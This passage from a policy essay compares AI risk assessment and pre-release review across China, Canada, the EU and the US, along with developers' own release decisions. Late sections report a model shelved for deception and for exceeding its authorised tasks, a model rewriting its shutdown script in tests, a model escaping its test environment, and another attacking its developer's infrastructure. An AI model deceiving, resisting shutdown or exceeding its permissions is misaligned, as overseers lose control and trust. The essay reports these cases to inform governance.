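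After the vendor's fix, the assessor might lower the probability for ethics only to 3, because a small sample cannot rule out a large gap. The product would fall to 9 and the overall grade to "general". China Briefing expects companies to design products and human oversight around a target grade. That would be good if it led the supermarket to review a random selection of rejected applicants, but bad if the vendor merely renamed the tool's task from "selection" to "decision support".

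### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government has used a scored method for longer. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. The rules took full effect in 2020, and in 2023 the government extended them to departments' internal services, including hiring.

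The assessment is a questionnaire with about a hundred questions. Some concern risks, such as whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable and how long the effects of a decision last. The rest concern safeguards, such as consultation, checks on data quality and a way to appeal. The questions about the algorithm cover whether it is secret and how hard it is to explain, but not its parameter count.

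Each answer earns points. The raw score is the department's risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the available safeguard points, the questionnaire takes 15 percent off the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result determines the impact level:

| Final score | Level | Typical effects | Must a person make the final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
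| 0–25% | I | Little or none, brief | No |
| 26–50% | II | Moderate, short-term | No |
| 51–75% | III | High, hard to reverse | Yes |
| 76–100% | IV | Very high, irreversible | Yes |

Suppose a department's answers about the hiring tool produced a raw score of 56 percent. If the department earned 79 percent of the safeguard points, the score would not change and the tool would stay at Level III. At 80 percent, the score would fall to 47.6 percent and the tool would drop to Level II. The department would then no longer need a person to make the final decision, even though human review might have been one of the reasons to consider the tool safe.

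The deduction changes the level only when the raw score is slightly above a boundary. A system with a raw score between 51 and about 58 percent can drop to Level II through good safeguards, but one with 65 percent stays at Level III regardless of its safeguards. This limits how far a department can lower a risky system's level by citing safeguards. It also means many departments have no incentive from the score to improve their safeguards, although the directive requires some at every level.

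### Judgement by committee and by the user

China's ethics review relies on a committee's decision rather than a score. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the trial measures that the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued on 3 April 2026. The measures apply to AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health or the environment, among other things.

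The person in charge of a project must submit its plan, data sources, expected users and a risk assessment to the organisation's own ethics committee or to an outside service centre. At least five committee members meet to consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. They normally have 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or reject it. They must review an approved project at least once a year.

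Three kinds of development need a second review by experts whom the authorities organise:

- human–machine systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve safety or health risks.

The experts have another 30 days to give their opinion, and the committee bases its final decision on it. These projects then have follow-up reviews at least every six months. The hospital's triage model could fall into the third group if it ranked patients without a nurse's involvement. A hiring tool fits none of the three groups, so the committee's decision would normally be final, however many applicants the tool affected. A project can also skip the second review if another procedure, such as the filing for generative AI, already covers ethics.

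The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27 of the AI Act, puts the duty on the organisation that uses a high-risk system. Before first use, it must describe:

- the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often;
- the groups of people whom the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they face;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if a harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

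The assessment has no score or pass mark. The organisation notifies the market surveillance authority of the results but does not need its approval. For systems on the Annex III list, the duty starts in December 2027, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements.

Article 27 covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. A city council using a hiring tool would therefore have to assess its effect on applicants' rights, but an ordinary supermarket using the same tool would not. The tool is high-risk under the Act in both cases, and its vendor has extensive duties.

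| Instrument | Who makes the judgement | Result | The supermarket's hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft standard | Developer or operator | One of five grades | Covered, probably as a recommendation |
| China's ethics review | Internal committee or service centre, sometimes outside experts too | Approval, changes or rejection | One review, if the project raises ethical risks |
| EU rights assessment | Organisation using the system | Written assessment | Exempt |
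| Canada's assessment | Federal department | One of four levels | Exempt |

Canada and the EU leave out private employers, who are likely to do most of the hiring. The Chinese scholars' draft law would require every developer or provider to consider discrimination before release.

### Assessments that organisations carry out on themselves

In all four instruments, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system does most of the assessing, and it has reasons to choose mild answers. If a vendor rated the severity of the supermarket's discrimination at 2 instead of 3, the grade would fall from major to relatively serious.

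Even when a law requires outside audits, the public may see few of them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year and to publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

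The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the rule covers only tools that play a large part in the decision. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool does. An outsider cannot tell an employer with nothing to report from one that has decided not to report. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found that the city's enforcement had also missed possible violations. City officials had checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

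Canada has a similar gap. In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden at Western University published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government. At the time, departments had published fewer than 20 impact assessments. Many of the tools probably did not make decisions that the directive covers. Even so, the published assessments are a poor sample for judging how well the questionnaire works. They record what departments expected to happen and include no later measurements of what did happen.

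Amsterdam went further and tested its expectations, as Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun describe in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (2025). The city built a small model that used 15 characteristics to select welfare applications for investigation. The first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than others, so the developers adjusted the training data. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the adjusted model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often and was no better than caseworkers at finding real problems, so the city dropped it.

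The city had consulted experts and tested for bias before the trial. A council representing welfare recipients had opposed the project anyway, because its members doubted that the city should treat applicants as suspects at all. The case strongly supports running a limited trial before full deployment and asking the people affected whether they want the system. But it is only one case, and a city that publishes its failures may be more careful than most.

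China addresses the problem of self-assessment by adding outside checks. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped prepare Framework 3.0, describes a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. The ethics measures also bar a service centre from doing both the first and second reviews of the same project.

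Outside assessors can also have conflicts of interest. China Briefing reports that firms charge between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for help with a single generative AI filing. A firm that depends on such fees has a reason to please its clients. Spot checks are more convincing because the company doesn't choose the checker, but they work only if regulators repeat some of the measurements rather than just read the report.

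### Values inside the scores

A grade of "major" depends heavily on value judgments, even though it looks like a measurement. In the hiring example, rating the severity of the discrimination at 2, 3 or 4 produces three different grades, and no experiment can show which is right. The grid's scoring also reflects a value judgment, because a very unlikely death (1 × 5) gets the same 5 points as a trivial annoyance that happens every day (5 × 1). Many people would reject that equivalence if asked about it directly.

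Defenders of scoring can reply that a committee makes the same value judgements without writing them down. With a score, an applicants' group can see that the assessor gave severity a 2 and argue for a 4. This holds as long as the ratings and the reasons for them are public. Canada requires departments to publish their results, but nothing in China Briefing's account of the Chinese draft suggests that companies would have to publish theirs.

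An assessor can also report how much the grade depends on disputed choices. For the hiring tool, the assessor would report a grade of "major", add that reasonable ratings ranged from "relatively serious" to "extraordinarily major", and explain what people disagreed about. Separate rules can cover rare catastrophes, for example by grading any risk of death as at least "relatively serious", however unlikely it seems.

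### Uses that nobody assessed

A supermarket might buy a model to rank job applicants and later use it to choose which staff to dismiss. The model would be the same, but the people affected would now lose an income they already had. Nobody could list all the later uses of a general chatbot before its release, so critics can fairly doubt whether a developer's assessment of its social impact means much.

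The EU and Canada make the user of a system responsible for judging its social impact. The best argument for this is that a user such as a city council knows its own applicants and procedures far better than a vendor does. The council may know much less about the model, so Article 27 of the EU's AI Act allows it to rely on an assessment the provider has already made. The vendor can help by stating which uses it has assessed. If the vendor wrote that a system was "tested for ranking applicants for shop work", a customer who wanted to use it to choose people for dismissal would know that new evidence was needed.

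Developers should assess the effects of a model's obvious uses before releasing it, even though many other uses are unknown. For example, anyone releasing a chatbot knows that people will ask it about their health and about elections, and can measure how often it misleads them.

### Social harm as a reason for censorship

"Social impact" is broad enough to cover almost anything a government dislikes. The Chinese list of projects that need a second ethics review includes models that can influence "social consciousness", and the draft grading standard has a domain for cognition. TC260's ethics guidelines of May 2026 also cover the development, provision and use of AI applications. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a reference document based on principles. China's content tests for chatbots already include political loyalty, and an official could use the list, the standard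 or the guidelines to mark down a model that accurately criticises the government.

Dropping opinion and belief from the assessment would avoid this, but it would also leave out real harms. For example, voters can miss their chance to vote if a chatbot gives them the wrong polling date. A more careful approach is to require the assessor to name the people harmed, explain how the harm would happen and show evidence that it does. That standard would include the wrong polling date but exclude "harming the country's image", which identifies nobody who loses a right, a job or their health.

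Assessors can also count suppressed speech as a harm. If a company made its chatbot refuse every question about an election to avoid giving wrong answers, assessors should record how many voters lost a useful source of information. The EU's method helps here because it starts from fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, so assessors have to consider censorship as a possible harm. Even a careful method protects speech much less where the law defines criticism of the state as a danger, because assessors have to apply that definition.

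## Reviewing the results, deciding on release and assessing again

After the assessor has recorded the system's scores, failures and remaining concerns, someone must decide whether to release it, who may be an official or a manager at the developer. They can approve it, approve it with conditions (such as keeping the model on the company's own servers), send it back for repairs, or refuse. The value of this review depends on what the reviewer sees, how much time they have and whether the developer must follow their decision.

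### China: filing that works like a licence

Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, requires providers to assess and file services that can shape public opinion. The assessment must follow "relevant provisions of the state", which the article does not name. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, a law firm's guide to the new rules, explains that an earlier draft required providers to submit the assessment to the national internet regulator before launch. The final text left out this requirement, but the regulator kept demanding the reports.

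In practice, a provider tests its service and sends a report of the results to the regulator's provincial office. Zhong Lun says these reports normally run to more than a hundred pages. Provincial officials check the documents and can try out the service before they pass the case to Beijing, where the national regulator makes the final decision and issues a filing number. The Interim Measures set no deadline for this assessment. An older one, under the 2018 rules on internet services, usually took less than a month from submission to approval.

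Delay probably costs companies more than paperwork does. Consultants charge up to 80,000 yuan for help with a filing. If a service was expected to earn 2 million yuan a month, a three-month wait would cost its provider 6 million yuan in revenue.

An application that only calls a model someone else has already filed can take a shorter route and register with the local office. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the regulator's latest notice, counts 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. Together with the June totals in Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), it shows how fast each group is growing:

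| Months of 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

The regulator now completes about 15 filings a week. If each report has a hundred pages, its staff receive at least 1,500 pages a week, so they may well rely more on spot tests than on close reading.

Registrations have more than tripled, and they rely largely on an assessment of someone else's model. That is reasonable for a tool that only summarises documents, but it would be a weak check on an application like AlienChat, whose developers added the components that elicited the obscene material.

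Zhong Lun calls the assessment the "toughest hurdle" before a product can enter the market, although filing is not supposed to mean permission. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the general public only at the end of August 2023, once it had government approval. Applications already online must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so customers and officials can easily spot one without a number. A company whose filing stalls may be worse off than one that is refused a licence, because it has no formal decision to challenge. The regulator counts only completed filings in its notices, so outsiders cannot work out how many applicants gave up.

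### The EU: certificates and reports

The EU requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. For most of the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring and emergency triage, the provider does the assessment itself, without an outside body. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, compares its technical documentation with the Act's rules on areas such as accuracy and human oversight, and confirms that it built the system as documented. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database.

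An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems, mainly when the provider has not fully applied the official standards. AI in products such as surgical robots goes through the product's own safety procedure, which often involves an outside body too.

The ten-person firm behind the hiring tool could therefore certify its own product. National authorities could later demand the documents and order the firm to withdraw the tool, but they would probably need a complaint or an inspection to find the problem. These duties don't start until December 2027.

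Most leading developers have signed the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 Code of Practice, which covers the largest models. They commit to writing a general safety framework and then, for each model, a report for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. In the report, the developer has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be. These conditions are especially useful because officials then know in advance what should make them reopen the case. Developers also commit to using independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

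The report is due by the time the model reaches the market. A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim version and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. Officials may therefore not see the full case for a model's safety until millions of people are using it. The Commission can still restrict or recall the model, which works for a hosted chatbot.

The code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and developers that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

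### The United States: publication and voluntary testing

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will allow 72 hours.

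*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, explains that California lets developers design their own precautions because they have most of the technical expertise. Developers must disclose the evidence, and public bodies get powers to verify it. Ziosi and colleagues think California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

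A developer could comply with the law by publishing a framework that allows a lot of risk. If it breaks its own framework, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the law's full duties.

Illinois has gone further by requiring large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls this the first such requirement in any state. A yearly audit can show that a company skips its own tests, but it may come months after the company releases a model.

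#### Executive Order 14409

Federal agencies can test models before release if the developer agrees. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave them 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The public would usually get the model after those partners.

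Because this trigger depends on tested capability, the 30-billion-parameter hacking model could qualify despite its modest size. But its 40-person developer would have to come forward, and could not check for itself whether the model met the classified threshold. The threshold also covers only hacking, so a model that was good at designing toxins but poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

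The order bars the use of this section to require a licence or any other form of permission. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless considers the framework voluntary only "in form", because the government has set up the means to review models before release. Developers that want government contracts may find it hard to refuse. However, if the agencies found something alarming, the order itself would give them no power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

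### Bills that would make review compulsory

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released a covered system without meeting these requirements would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

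The bill requires the developer to cooperate with testing but not to pass any test, so the requirement isn't a licence. The department would write a report on the risks and recommend precautions, but the developer could release the model regardless. The bill also sets no waiting period, so a company that had supplied everything officials asked for could apparently release its model before they finished testing.

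One purpose of the bill is to gather evidence for a stricter system. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing. The department could propose replacing the compute threshold with another definition, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution, so the threshold could easily go out of date.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns against building superintelligence. Its post *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes the bill as a foundation for preventing catastrophes and finds only small faults in it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate commerce committee on 29 September 2025, the day the senators introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January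 2027.

Three stricter bills, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, have not become law either.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not require evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

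Requiring a court's agreement would protect developers from arbitrary officials, but the word "imminent" is a problem for open-weight models. An attacker might need six months to turn a downloaded model into a weapon, so on release day the government could not show that an attack was imminent, even though that would be its last chance to keep the weights private.

### Who can say no

| Scheme | Who checks | What they see | Time allowed | Can they stop a release? |
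|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's filing | Provider, then regulators | Report, supporting documents and the service | No set deadline | In practice, yes |
| EU conformity assessment, most listed uses | Provider | Its own records and system | As long as it likes | Outsiders can't beforehand, but authorities can order withdrawal |
| EU Code of Practice | Developer, outside evaluators, AI Office | AI Office gets the model report and can ask for more | Full report due up to 15 working days after release | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or recall |
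| California's SB 53 | Developer | The public sees a framework and summaries | Published by release | No |
| Illinois audits | Paid auditor | The developer's safety practices | Yearly from 2028 | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | The model | Up to 30 days | No |
| Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Energy Department | Code, data and weights on request | No set period | Only if the developer doesn't cooperate |

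Of the outside reviewers discussed here, only China's can normally hold up a release, and the tests they rely on mostly concern banned content. American agencies are probably much better placed to find a dangerous hacking ability, because they can run secret tests with the help of intelligence staff, but the agencies would then have to persuade the developer to act.

A better design would give a capable state laboratory a fixed period to review the results, which it could extend once if it gave its reasons in writing. If officials missed the deadline, the developer could release the model as a hosted service. This is a reasonable default because officials can still intervene later. An open-weight release should require explicit approval.

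### When developers decide for themselves

Developers made the best-known decisions against release in 2026. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says the company expected to put it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

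Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions accurately. A rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than the current one is easy to apply, and it doesn't require anyone to agree on how much deception is acceptable. But if the current model is already too deceptive, the rule could allow the release of another that is just as bad. A more capable model could also match its predecessor's rate of deception and still do more damage, because users would trust it with bigger jobs.

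OpenAI gave up a product that it had advertised as state of the art, so its internal review had some influence. The commercial loss may have been modest, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The review would face a harder test if a flaw took a year to fix while competitors kept releasing new models.

Anthropic's restriction is broader. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause on general release of new frontier models until the company's filters against misuse improve. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the company also postponed the next model's pretraining from November to January. The pause on release depends on the quality of the safeguards rather than on a bad result for one model. It still allows Anthropic to supply selected customers, and the company decides when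 the filters are good enough.

DeepSeek published a risk policy on 3 December. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists four areas of concern: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that other companies offer only as a service.

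| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a documented safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

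Sorting by area makes sense because a model with mediocre average scores could still be the best in the world at hacking. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts when necessary. Some members therefore work for departments that want the model released. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will separate the teams that test models from those that manage releases, which should help. It also says that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and does not promise to publish its full analyses for the top tier. But future model cards will state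 which risks the company evaluated and why it proceeded with the release. Liu doubts that a company will always keep such promises when they conflict with its commercial interests.

All three companies could reverse these decisions without anyone else's approval. A law could make the decisions more dependable by requiring developers to write down, before testing, which results would stop a release, and to explain any later changes to those criteria to the regulator.

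### What should reopen an assessment

#### A major update

The EU requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, which means an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Providers can describe some changes in advance. If the hospital's model will be retrained on new patients every month, the provider can document and test the permitted range of changes at the start, and retraining within that range will not count as a substantial modification.

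China's filing rules allow for amendments, but the official notice for September and October lists only one amendment. Even if each of the 1,245 filed services changed its model once a year, about 200 would have done so in those two months. Some providers may file a new version as a new service, and the notice may count only certain kinds of change. Still, most updates probably reach users without a new review by the national regulator.

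Repeating a full assessment for every small update would be wasteful. A developer could instead rerun a short test and compare the results, but small declines are hard to detect. Suppose an update lowers a chatbot's true pass rate from 90 to 88 percent. With 1,000 fresh questions for each version, the difference would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. The assessor would need about 3,800 questions per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the decline.

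Small declines also add up. If the pass rate started at 90 percent and each of ten updates lowered it by half a percentage point, it would fall to 85 percent, though no single comparison would look alarming. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last fully assessed version as well as with the previous update. A test of 1,000 questions would very probably reveal a five-point drop.

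#### Fine-tuning by someone else

The EU's threshold for modified models is one-third of the original training compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. Fine-tuning that model on ten million tokens could be enough to remove many of its refusals, and takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or two millionths of the threshold.

The threshold spares thousands of small companies from documenting a model they barely changed, but it is far too high to serve as a trigger for a new assessment. A company that offers a modified model to the public should at least repeat the refusal and capability tests, regardless of how much training it did. This could take an afternoon for an adapter that teaches a model a bank's product names.

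#### A new use

A user can also create a high-risk system without training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. An employer that told an office chatbot to rank job applicants could become responsible for the conformity assessment. Many employers will not realise this, so the chatbot's supplier should warn them in its instructions.

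#### An incident

China's 2018 rules on internet services require a new assessment when the spread of harmful information shows that existing safeguards are inadequate. Officials can also order one in writing. Under the EU code, developers update a model's report after a serious incident or near miss, including one that involves a similar model from another company. That last provision is valuable, since Anthropic searched its own test records for break-ins only after OpenAI had disclosed one.

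The new assessment should examine the tests as well as the model. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice that the original test questions could never have revealed, fixing that answer and rerunning the same questions would show little.

#### The passing of time

A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights, since users find new jailbreaks, connect it to new tools and let it reason for longer. The EU code therefore calls for a new report at least every six months on a developer's most capable models, with exceptions if nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them. Illinois has set a one-year interval for its audits, and the Chinese scholars chose the same interval for critical AI.

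Reassessing the hospital's triage model once a year is probably enough, provided that staff monitor its error rate in between. A year is too long for a leading general model, because models went from first completing the UK institute's easier cyber range to completing its hardest one in about eight months. An assessor relying on the earlier result would have needed to redo the assessment well before the year ended.

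### Open weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, a reassessment can lead to a warning but not to the model's withdrawal. The first assessment therefore has to cover what users could do to the model later.

The assessment also has to cover the model without the online service's filters. ChinaTechNews describes tests by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of cases without the filters and in 12 percent with them. Testing only the online service would have understated the rate that a person running the weights at home might see.

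DeepSeek's policy treats publishing a model's weights and running it as a service as separate decisions. It requires tests without service filters for every model DeepSeek plans to publish, and good performance online is not enough to qualify a model for download.

The weakest part of the policy is its use of rival models as a baseline. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and a new DeepSeek model scores 55. The new model is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If a competitor then publishes a model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the standard assessment, although its hacking ability has not changed.

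DeepSeek could defend this by arguing that criminals would use the competitor's model anyway, so publishing a weaker one adds little risk. That is a strong argument for a single release. Over many releases, however, the baseline can only rise, because nobody can withdraw the strongest open-weight model. If every developer followed the same rule, one careless release would loosen the conditions for all of them. The red lines don't depend on what competitors release, so DeepSeek should check L1 models against them too.

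Developers can also remove the dangerous ability. MiniMax restricted some of M4's capabilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a small number of Chinese research institutions, Ma reports. In tests, the full model had chained vulnerabilities together to attack MiniMax's own infrastructure, and the company strengthened its defences as a result. The restriction protects the public only if fine-tuning cannot undo it.

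A developer can also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. Suppose three months of public use would have a 5 percent chance of exposing a serious flaw. The flaw would cause $500 million of damage if the weights were already out, but only $20 million if the developer could fix its own service. Waiting would then prevent an expected $24 million of damage (5 percent of $480 million). It would be worthwhile if researchers and companies lost less than that by not having the weights for three months.

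That loss could be large. ChinaTechNews notes that defenders can run an open-weight model on their own machines and that the open-source community can use it to build safety tools. A hospital might also need a local model because it cannot send patient records to a company abroad. Waiting three months to release a model that is no better at hacking than those already available would probably do more harm than good. But a developer should normally wait if its model is better at hacking than any other open-weight model.

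### Models used inside the company

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. This was the incident that reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. An assessment due on the day of public release would have come too late for the escaped model, which got out during testing.

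The Risk Evaluation Act shows how difficult it is to write a rule that covers internal use. The bill defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban on deployment would not cover a model that only the company's own staff use. But the separate duty to take part in federal testing applies to developers of systems meant for commerce, including developers that have taken steps to begin a training run. Officials could demand information about a future product while it was still in training. An internal model that the company never intended to sell might be subject to neither the ban nor the testing duty.

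OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different safeguards for three stages of a model's life. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. During internal deployment, it tests their alignment and closely monitors what they do. During external deployment, it also has to protect against large-scale misuse. Internal deployment needs its own written approval. An internal model may have few users, but they can include engineers with access to the company's code, its computing clusters and the weights of other models.

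A company could widen access gradually. A small team might use the model for two weeks without giving it access to the internet or to training code, and a reviewer outside the research department could then decide whether more people should have it. Anthropic is trying something similar. Amodei announced in November that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. The wait will be useful only if testers examine the model during that time and can extend the wait when they find a problem.

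In California, developers with the full duties must send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are one of the few ways for officials to learn about a model before release. They matter more as AI does more of the work of building its successors, which Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to respond to. Three months is a long interval, because if a company starts using a model the day after it sends a summary, the state may not hear about that model for another quarter. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra.
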